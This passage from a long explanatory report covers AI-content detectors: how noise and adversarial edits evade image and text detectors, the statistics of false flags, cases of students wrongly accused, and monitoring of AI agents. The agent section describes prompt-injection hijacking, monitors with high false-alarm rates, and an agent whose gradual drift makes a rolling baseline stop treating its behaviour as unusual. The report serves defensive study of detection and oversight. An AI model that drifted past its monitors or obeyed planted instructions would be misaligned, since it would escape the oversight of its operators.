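| FakeShield | 64 | 47% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 67% | 22% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 96% | 22% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23% |

Every detector had a serious weakness, but a program picked at random would usually fail. The weaknesses also differed between detectors. Imitating a scanned print worked on 25% of images against SIDA-13B and 4% against FakeVLM. Applying more programs in a row did not reliably help, as success peaked at four programs for FakeVLM and three for SIDA-13B. When eight of the most effective programs could be used in any combination, more than 80% of images had at least one version that passed each detector. But finding that version could take up to 1,275 attempts per image, and someone would have to see the detector's verdict after each attempt to know whether it had worked.

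None of the six detectors measures only predictability, so vulnerability to noise is not limited to predictability scores. Because the benchmark contains no real photographs, it can't show how a stricter threshold would affect photographers.

Changes can be much smaller when they target the way a detector works. Reconstruction detectors such as AEROBLADE flag images that an autoencoder reproduces well. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) used the autoencoder itself to find changes that make generated images harder to reproduce. Changing each colour value by at most 3 or 4 steps on a scale of 256 brought the AUROC of three detectors to 0.5 or below. For the same loss of detection, these changes generally altered the image's appearance less than JPEG compression, blur or random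 noise did.

Here too, a second measurement can catch images that have been altered too much. One of the three detectors, RDD, has an optional score based on how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the image in its compressed form. On unaltered Midjourney images, this score was about as accurate as guessing. It became more accurate as Demchenko and colleagues made larger changes, because the altered images looked less like those the diffusion model was trained on. The improvement was large against one of their two methods and much smaller against the other.

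### Moving the threshold to catch noisier text

The operator of a perplexity detector can respond to noise by raising the threshold, but this flags more people. In the earlier example, five machine texts had perplexities of 8, 11, 14, 17 and 21, and five human texts had perplexities of 12, 18, 22, 27 and 35. Noise that adds half a bit per token, as in the 200-token example, raises the machine texts' perplexities to about 11.3, 15.6, 19.8, 24.0 and 29.7.

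| Threshold | Machine texts caught, before noise | Machine texts caught, after noise | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 25 | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Adding noise to machine texts lowers the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.60. To catch 60% of those texts again, the operator has to raise the threshold, which flags twice as many people as before. The newly flagged people haven't changed how they write, and those who write most predictably were already flagged under the old threshold. Some honest writers respond by making their own prose less predictable.

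### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, whatever features it uses. It depends on the total variation distance between machine text and human text:

TV = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|

The sum runs over all possible texts, and TV equals one minus the overlap between the two sources. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. TV is also the largest gap any detector can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. So if a detector flags 1% of human texts and TV is 0.2, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

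In general, the true-positive rate can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. AUROC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging this ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

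The formula doesn't give the size of TV in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as models imitate people better, and their estimates did fall as GPT-2 models got larger. They acknowledge that measuring it for real text is extremely difficult. TV must be at least as large as a detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, so a good detector provides a useful minimum. Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test suggest a TV close to 1 for plainly prompted passages and around 0.9 or more for imitations of an author's style.

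Evading a detector does not prove that TV is small, because the detector may be using the wrong features. Text with a perplexity of 300 to 400 may well be further from human writing than ordinary AI text, even though it evades a detector that checks only for low perplexity.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe when a detector can see more text. If a source provides n independent samples, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, however small it is for one sample, provided it isn't zero. The number of samples needed for an AUROC of A grows roughly as

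n ∝ (1 / TV²) × log( 1 / (1 − A) )

Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed. The paper's example is a social media account, where a detector can examine hundreds of posts together.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two samples instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. That is a larger gain than a second independent sample would normally give. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the AUROC would rise only to about 0.81, so something else about the two tests probably differed. Other experiments by the same researchers also found that detection improves with more text. As passages got longer, detectors went from near guessing to an AUROC of about 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect.

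Collecting more text to improve detection helps less with a single essay or patent claim, where there may be no more to collect. The sentences of a longer document share a subject and an author, so they are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence raises the number of samples needed for detection.

More text can make a false flag more likely if the detector compares a writer with the wrong human source. Suppose a patent drafter's claims average a perplexity of 12, and the detector flags anything below 15. A single claim might score above 15 by chance, but the average over fifty claims will be close to 12, so the detector will flag the drafter almost every time.

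## What a false flag costs the person flagged

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely it is that the author is innocent. That depends on the share of essays that are machine-written as well as the detector's false-positive rate.

Suppose a college runs 10,000 essays through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays and catches 90% of machine-written ones. If 1,000 essays are machine-written, the detector flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 honest ones, so 9% of the flagged essays are innocent. If only 100 are machine-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 honest ones, so 52% are innocent. In general,

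innocent share of flags = f(1 − b) / [ f(1 − b) + d × b ]

where f is the false-positive rate, d is the share of machine texts caught and b is the share of all texts that are machine-written.

| False-positive rate | Machine-written share | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| 1% | 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
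| 61.3% | 10% | 900 | 5,517 | 86% |

The last row uses the rate at which Fast-DetectGPT flagged human-written patent claims in Banerjee's study, and it still assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI-written text. Human-written claims make up 90% of all claims before screening and 86% of those flagged, so a flag gives a patent office almost no evidence that AI wrote a claim.

A survey of undergraduates gives a rough idea of b for student work. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. About two-thirds of the students used generative AI, according to Kapoor's interview with Chirikov, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, which is about 6% of everyone surveyed. If 6% of essays were machine-written, 15% of the flags in the college example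 would be false.

The survey counted students rather than essays, and a student who cheats once may not cheat every time. But Chirikov calls the figure conservative, and the data are old. The philosopher Kumar (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* that models now do acceptable work even in advanced courses. If half of all essays were machine-written, only about 1% of the flags would be false. Honest students would be no safer, though, because the detector would still flag 1% of their essays.

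### Repeated screening

Some students now have a detector check every assignment. Sharkey (2026), in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms*, describes colleges connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas, the software students use to hand in work. Pangram can then scan each submission automatically. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written work and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 pieces of their own work during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

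When a person's style causes a false flag, that person is more likely to be flagged again. The detector could average the same 1% by wrongly flagging one in ten essays by a tenth of the students and none by the rest. Fewer students would ever be falsely flagged, but each student in that tenth could expect four false flags in 40 essays.

A second flag is then much weaker evidence than an instructor might think. If errors are independent, the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a machine-written essay as an honest one, so two flags look damning. But if it flags one in ten of a student's own essays, it is only nine times as likely to flag a machine-written one. If it always flags a patent drafter's claims, even the fiftieth flag is no evidence that a machine wrote them.

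### Accusations against students

NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes the case of Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland who was accused of using AI on three assignments in two classes in autumn 2025. For one, about the music she listens to, her teacher sent a screenshot from an unnamed detector that gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Even taken at face value, that figure would mean she probably hadn't. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector, but the teacher didn't reply, and she got a lower grade. Her mother met the teacher in November and says the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI.

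Court records give more detail about Orion Newby, an autistic student in his first term at Adelphi University in New York. In November 2024, his professor gave his essay a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby had worked on the essay with a tutor from a university support programme. He denied using AI and submitted results from Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, which both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. Adelphi's academic integrity officer upheld the accusation, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop, and then rejected his appeal.

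Newby sued, and in January 2026 Judge Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The professor had sent Newby an email that weakened the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored the two favourable detector results, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The ruling did not settle who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin is accurate. The favourable results were also weak evidence, because ZeroGPT missed 19% of ordinary ChatGPT essays in Weichert and Dimobi's test.

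Newby's mother told Newsday that the family's legal costs ran to six figures. The workshop was a mild penalty, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion. Adelphi argued that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had also relied on ten years' experience and on the essay's content.

Most other lawsuits have gone worse for students or remain undecided. The table draws on the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), kept by GradPilot, a company that sells help with essays, and on later news reports.

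| Case | Tool | What happened to the student | Outcome in court | Accusation shown false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang v. University of Minnesota | GPTZero and faculty judgment | Expulsion | State appeal court upheld it, February 2026 | No |
| Rignol v. Yale | GPTZero | Suspension | Pending in June 2026 | No ruling |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | No detector named | Probation and a reflective essay | Pending in July 2026 | No ruling |
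| Kato v. Palo Alto schools | Turnitin, 76% | Rewrote an essay by hand | Family dropped the suit, September 2026 | No |

In the Michigan case, the complaint alleges that the instructor gave an AI the student's own outline and treated the similarity between its essay and hers as proof that she had used AI. This is an improvised test of predictability with the usual flaw, since an outline determines much of an essay no matter who writes it. The student has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that writing traits related to her disabilities could look like AI. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let her sue under a pseudonym. To contest the finding in court, she must publicly attach her name to both the accusation and her diagnoses.

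The Palo Alto suit alleged that male and Asian students were more likely to be flagged. The family's lawyer claimed that dozens of students had been falsely accused, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*. The family dropped the suit before any court tested either claim.

Universities resolve many cases without a lawsuit. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused*, that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown had successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work. A successful appeal doesn't by itself prove who wrote the assignments. Flagged students may also face delays. Louisiana State University uses Turnitin and admits that the tool produces both false positives and false negatives. A first-year student there was still waiting for a resolution in January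 2026, according to WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026).

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, surveyed 1,045 teenagers aged 13 to 18 for research published in 2024. About 10% said that someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, but nobody checked who had written it. Klein's *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2024) reports that the share was 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Latino teenagers and 7% among white teenagers. The survey can't establish the cause of this gap. Computing's *Black students more likely to be accused of using AI at school* blames racial bias in the detectors, but the gap could also come from teachers' suspicions or from differences in which schools use detectors. With 1,045 respondents, the subgroup figures are also imprecise.

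### Lost commissions and public scores

Sally McGraw, a nonfiction writer for more than 20 years, sent a prospective client a writing sample, hoping to develop a book proposal. The client replied that several detectors, which neither has publicly named, had flagged it as AI. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), McGraw says she wrote the sample herself and believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. The client confirmed the screening but said the decision was based on experience and fit. Nobody has independently shown the flags to be false.

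The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when so many AI-written stories arrived that it had to stop taking submissions for a while. Its editor, Neil Clarke, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that editors who suspect a story is AI-written should reject it without accusing the writer. This protects the writer's reputation, but a writer who never hears about a false flag can't contest it. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a contract because of a false positive.

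A correct flag can still do unfair damage. Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at Berkeley, used AI to edit an opinion piece for a newspaper that allows it. The student newspaper ran the piece through Pangram and printed the score, 33%. According to Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, Stankova was soon defending herself, and nobody discussed her argument about university admissions. The Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten a *Financial Times* essay, which scored above 70%. His use of AI broke the newspaper's rules, though he said he hadn't known about them. Photographers could face similar suspicion if a detector flags their phone pictures.

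### Writing to avoid a flag

Ostovitz now runs every assignment through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour each time. McGraw avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that inconsistency will look human. Both are making their prose worse, or at least less their own, to avoid being flagged.

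Other people collect evidence in advance. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* describes forums where City University of New York students advise each other to keep a record of how they wrote a paper, disclose the scores it got from detectors, and be ready to talk through it. One student worried that revising a long paper to pass a detector would make the writing less mature. At LaGuardia Community College, an instructor suspected a student because the paper seemed too polished compared with the student's spoken English. The student had used Grammarly to revise it and offered version histories as proof. The instructor cleared the paper but warned the student about using Grammarly and the thesaurus.

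People can also use AI to sound less like AI, as Liang and colleagues did with the TOEFL essays in 2023. This still works on current detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after a light AI edit of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 49%. After a "humanizer" had altered AI-labelled rewrites, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A machine did change the edited abstracts, so flagging them isn't plainly an error, but many rules permit such editing. An author who uses AI within those rules is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who hides AI use.

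Admitting to AI use is also risky. Academics have not agreed on where acceptable help ends and dishonesty begins, and *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that fear of bias discourages many of them from disclosing that they used AI.

### Why an accused person can't check the score

A plagiarism checker points to a source, so the student, the teacher and a hearing panel can all compare the two passages. Goldbach, who used to build such tools, notes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a match and a publication date would stand up in a hearing. An AI detector provides no source. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* gives this as one reason for not adopting Turnitin's detector, since neither teachers nor students could click through to a comparison. Chambers and Kelley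 make the same point about AI detectors in general.

The meaning of the number can itself be unclear. Schnell asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Turnitin's percentage is an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated, while GPTZero's is a likelihood that AI wrote it, so a student with a score of 76% would face a different accusation depending on which company's detector was used.

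A person accused because of a simple perplexity detector could repeat the calculation with the same scoring model. But getting the same score would confirm only that the text is predictable, which an honest writer of formulaic prose might already admit. A second detector would only add another score that nobody can check.

The date of a text can prove that a flag is false, but mostly for work that predates capable AI. The science blogger Janelle Shane ran passages from her own 2019 book through a detector, which labeled one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence. This is a clear false positive only because the book is older than the tools that could have written it. A student accused of using AI on an essay from last week can't use the date as proof.

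### What happens without detectors

Undetected cheating also harms honest students. Chirikov warns that AI use on assignments can inflate grades across a whole course, and that employers and others will find it harder to trust a degree if everyone gets excellent marks. Goldbach reports on research that England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published in November 2026. The research, which drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little effort.

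Some current detectors also rarely flag human writing, as in Epoch AI's test. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that the latest general-purpose models matched trained detectors overall when asked to judge who wrote a text, with false-positive rates near zero on 9,687 human documents. At a rate of 0.1%, only 1% of the flags in the college example would be false. Such low rates may not hold for patent claims and other formulaic writing.

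Getting rid of detectors would not end false accusations, because teachers would still suspect students of using AI. Neither the Michigan student nor the one at LaGuardia was accused on the basis of a named detector. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors at Washington State University, cites research in which even experts wrongly identified 4% or more of human texts as AI. If a teacher wrongly flagged 4% of human essays and caught 90% of machine-written ones, 29% of the teacher's accusations in the college example would be false, compared with 9% of the detector's.

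### Safeguards

How certain an institution should be before it punishes someone depends on how bad each mistake is. If punishing an honest student is k times as bad as letting a cheat go, the institution should punish only when the probability of guilt is above k/(k + 1). For k = 10, that is 10/11, or about 91%. If a tenth of essays are machine-written and a detector catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate, it produces 900 true flags for every 90 false ones. The probability that a flagged student is guilty is then exactly 10/11, which leaves no margin.

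Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. It had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in autumn 2024, and Davis estimates that a 1% error rate would have produced almost 1,485 false flags. The number at that rate would be somewhat lower, since some of the work was presumably AI-written. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result without other evidence. Those students had gone through a hearing because of a score they couldn't see in advance, though the finding doesn't prove they were innocent.

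Washington State University does not let anyone use a detector as the sole support for a case. Its *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* requires instructors to gather evidence, tell the student what the allegation is and try to meet them before deciding. The student can then appeal to a separate board, which Newby could not do at Adelphi. Some staff objected to losing Turnitin's AI detector in the middle of a term. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records their worry about cheating in online and writing-heavy courses.

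Other institutions keep the software but limit how they use its flags. Broward County's public schools in Florida are paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin, and use its scores to start conversations rather than to set grades. John Grady, a teacher near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks the revision history for how long the student spent writing and how many edits they made, then asks the student about it.

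A rule against relying on a detector alone helps only if the other evidence is independent of the detector. Newby's professor supported the Turnitin score by saying that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student. But smooth, conventional prose can raise both a detector's score and a reader's suspicion, so both judgments may be wrong for the same reason. A revision history or a conversation about the essay provides information that isn't in the finished text. Students can forge such evidence, though they may be caught. One of Kumar's students produced a chat log with a supposed first draft, but Pangram scored the draft as 100% AI, and the log showed that the chat had begun after Kumar confronted the student.

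Teachers can still use their own detectors after a school gives up its licence. Ostovitz's school district doesn't pay for one and advises staff not to rely on them, but her teacher used one anyway. Teachers who choose their own tools have to rely on what vendors advertise. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the company Workado from making unsupported claims about a detector it had advertised as 98% accurate. According to GradPilot, the commission put the detector's accuracy at about 53%.

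Some teachers avoid the question of authorship by having students write by hand in class or take oral exams. Chirikov cautions that these tests cover a narrow range of skills, and that students also need to learn to write pieces that take weeks to draft and revise.

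## Judging AI agents by how usual their actions are

In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a link or sending an email, receives the result, and then chooses the next action. People judge agents by how usual their behaviour is in two opposite ways. Website owners, who want to tell agents from human visitors, treat very regular behaviour as a sign of a machine, much as the original GPTZero treated low burstiness. Companies that run agents treat unusual behaviour as a sign that a run has gone wrong.

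### Telling agents from people on websites

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents on it 1,000 times each, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. They also had 56 students do each task three times on their own computers. The site recorded keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements.

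The students paused longer between keystrokes than any agent did, and their pauses varied more. Agents that typed key by key averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, while others pasted their text or filled in the field directly. The time students spent scrolling also varied more. In one of the clearest differences, every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to its target, whereas a person's travels across the screen.

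A classifier that used 50 measures of behaviour told the students and the seven agents apart with an F1 score of 0.999. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to the tasks. Mistaking one agent for another also lowers the score, so it doesn't show the share of people the classifier would flag.

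Adding details of each visitor's browser and computer raised the score on unseen tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. This may overstate how well the method works, because the students used their own machines and the agents ran on different ones. If someone ran an agent in the browser on their own laptop, those details would be much the same as when they browse without it.

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, added scripted bots, which follow fixed rules without a language model. They recorded 720 visits to a shopping site, 72 of them made by 12 people, and counted events such as pointer movements and scrolls in each visit. The counts varied most from visit to visit for people and generally least for bots, with agents often in between.

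Four kinds of classifier correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test set, and their only errors were confusing bots with agents. But those 24 visits came from four people, so a website using these classifiers could still wrongly flag many honest visitors.

Speed was a poor guide. The median gap between page requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 for people and 0.4 for bots, and Xu and Li warn that such timing is easy to alter. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, rates activity at a non-human pace as a low-value sign because it is easy to mimic.

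Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, used a classifier that combined behaviour with details of the network connection. It distinguished people, ordinary web crawlers and six types of agent in every test case. However, an agent's behaviour changed with the page's content and the test conditions, so perfect accuracy on one test site may not carry over to another.

### Visitors who don't use a mouse

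Some people navigate entirely by keyboard, often because of a disability, and produce no mouse movements. In *WebsiteBot Plug-in and Flagging Users with Accessibility Challenges*, a post on an Adobe forum, catherine_kumseun (2021) asked whether a new plug-in might misclassify them, because it treated desktop visitors who didn't move a mouse as likely bots. How often bot detectors flag people who use a keyboard or assistive software is unclear, because the post reports no measurements and the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Xu and Li included too few people to tell.

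There is better evidence of the difficulty a flag causes them. Websites often respond to a suspected bot with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports a 2023–24 survey in which users of screen readers, which read pages aloud, ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web.

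### Ordinary programs that behave like agents

Employers who look for unapproved agents on work computers have a similar difficulty. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so do software installers and administrators' scripts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls a program a "behavioural twin" if it does the same things as an agent but connects to a service that isn't AI.

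The researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads on one workstation, five times each. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program is contacting, flagged none of the twins and caught each agent in most of its runs.

The test was small, but the reason it failed applies more widely. If an agent and an installer behave identically, no rule based on behaviour can tell them apart, just as no text detector can tell apart two identical patent claims.

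### Learning what a normal run looks like

Companies that monitor their own agents work from the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results. A typical monitor works as follows:

1. The operator collects trajectories from runs that seem to have gone well.
2. Software turns each trajectory into numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool or which action followed which.
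3. A model learns the usual range of those numbers, which becomes the baseline.
4. The monitor scores each new trajectory by how far it deviates from the baseline, and flags it if the score is above a threshold.

A monitor could score each action by its surprisal. Suppose an invoice-processing agent, in normal runs, follows "open invoice" with "record payment" 90% of the time and "delete record" 0.1% of the time. The surprisals are 0.15 and 10 bits, so the monitor would flag the deletion. A perplexity detector uses the same quantity but flags text with low surprisal.

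How well a monitor detects unusual runs depends heavily on how it summarises them. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first turned each step into an embedding and averaged the embeddings over the whole run, then used three standard anomaly detectors to look for averages far from those of normal runs. To create bad runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. For example, an agent changing a customer's phone services might also check for phone-tower maintenance.

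The best of the three detectors had an F1 score of 0.69. The others scored 0.55 and 0.53, below the 0.63 or so that flagging every run would have scored. Averaging hid the bad steps, because one bad step in a run of ten moves the average by only a tenth of that step's distance from normal, which may be less than the usual variation between good runs. Perplexity hides a few odd tokens in a long text in the same way.

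Advani's final version processes the steps in order, and its training minimises two errors at once:

loss = mismatch between task and trajectory + 0.5 × reconstruction error

The first part is small when the network places a task closer to its own trajectory than to those of other tasks. The second is small when the network can compress a trajectory and then rebuild its steps accurately. Because the network learns only from good runs, it should rebuild bad ones poorly.

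This version reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two datasets. In a separate comparison, reconstruction alone scored 0.75, task matching alone 0.82, and the two together 0.92. Knowing what the agent was supposed to do was therefore more useful than knowing what runs usually look like. Ashkenazi and colleagues similarly found that guessing the programmer's task greatly improved detection for code.

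The network still rebuilt long valid runs less accurately than short ones and wrongly flagged more of them, so its F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more.

Developers can also train a monitor on labelled examples of bad runs, as Pangram's developers do with AI text. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made faulty versions of more than 31,000 good runs by inserting errors, pointless loops or extra work after the task was finished. Each step of a loop can look sensible, so a monitor that scores steps separately may miss it. A small model trained on these pairs was better than general-purpose models at identifying faulty runs and finding the first bad step. But the researchers designed the faults it learned from, and real ones may look different.

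### When the baseline moves with the agent

An agent's normal behaviour can change, so some monitors keep updating the baseline from the agent's recent history. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated a slow, unwelcome change in behaviour. At first, the agent chose low-risk tools 75% of the time, medium-risk tools 20% and high-risk tools 5%. Over the next 250 steps, the mix shifted steadily towards 15%, 75% and 10%.

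The monitor compared the agent's recent mix of tools, P, with the mix in its history, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measures the mismatch between a text's source and its scoring model. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tools in common. For the agent's first and last mixes, it is about 0.29.

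The monitor's score rose to 0.388 at step 261 and then fell to 0.270 by step 299, although the agent was still moving away from its original behaviour. According to Fernandez, the history by then contained so many of the new choices that they no longer looked unusual.

A single scripted simulation is weak evidence for this explanation. The monitor's score was noisy because it used a window of only 30 steps, and a noisy score usually falls after its peak. The peak was also above 0.29, which suggests chance contributed to it. But the explanation is sound in principle, since a monitor that learns from whatever an agent does will eventually treat that behavior as normal.

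Fernandez instead freezes the baseline after the first 50 steps. The frozen score rose during the drift and ended at 0.217. It is on a different scale from the 0.270 score because it also includes the riskiness of the tools and how far the agent delegates work to other agents.

But a frozen baseline will eventually cause false alarms. If an operator gives an agent a new kind of work, its runs will look unusual until someone approves a new baseline. New phone cameras may cause the same problem for image detectors. Unlike new cameras, though, a misbehaving agent can gradually change the baseline it is judged against if that baseline is a rolling one.

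### Rare attacks and harmless look-alikes

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it will process, such as a web page or an email. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviews 11 evaluations of monitors for hijacked or faulty agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Successful attacks are probably much rarer in real use.

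They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic trajectories. Most of the detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as harmless runs. The exception was AlignmentCheck, a Meta tool that prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. The table applies the measured error rates to 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contain an attack.

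| What the detector uses | AUROC | Attacks flagged, of 20 | Harmless sessions flagged, of 980 | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as run length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 16 | 278 | 5% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 15 | 188 | 8% |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 14 | 44 | 24% |
| All the words in the record | 0.999 | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck, with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 17 | 217 | 7% |

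The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would still produce about 12 false alerts for every real one. The arithmetic is the same as for flagged essays, with attacks in place of cheating. The word-based detector failed completely on a second benchmark after appearing to solve the problem on the first.

The share of alerts that are real depends as much on the kind of harmless work an agent does as on how rare attacks are. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that resembled attacks. If all the harmless runs were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts would be real attacks, compared with only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

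A monitor may flag these look-alikes by mistake, as a detector may flag human-written patent claims, but for being unconventional rather than too conventional. The harm also differs, since a false alert about an agent mainly wastes an analyst's time or delays a task.

### New tools and new benchmarks

Operators often give agents new tools. To imitate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from detectors that they had trained on AgentDrift.

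| What the detector uses | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | Harmless runs flagged, all known | Harmless runs flagged, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The best of these three detectors became the worst as unfamiliar tools became more common, with the ranking beginning to change when about half of the tool calls involved them. The training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors had not learned a sensible way to treat one, and this happened to push their scores towards "attack".

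Hiding a fifth of the tool names from the order-based detector during training largely fixed the false alarms. The detector then flagged only 5% to 7% of harmless runs, however many tools were unfamiliar in the test. Its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

Code detectors had a similar weakness in *AICD Bench*, where they flagged human programs unlike those they had trained on.

Next, Abbasi and colleagues took detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recordings of real models using tools for email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The table compares their AUROC with that of detectors trained on AgentDojo itself.

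| What the detector uses | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| All the words in the record | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo. The word-based detector had apparently learned patterns that came from how each benchmark's data was made. In AgentDrift's training set, the number 2026 appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless runs but fewer than 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every hijacked run and in no harmless one. A near-perfect score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show that a detector can recognise a hijacked agent.

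AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. That score may be slightly too high, because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on the same benchmark.

### Combining weak signals

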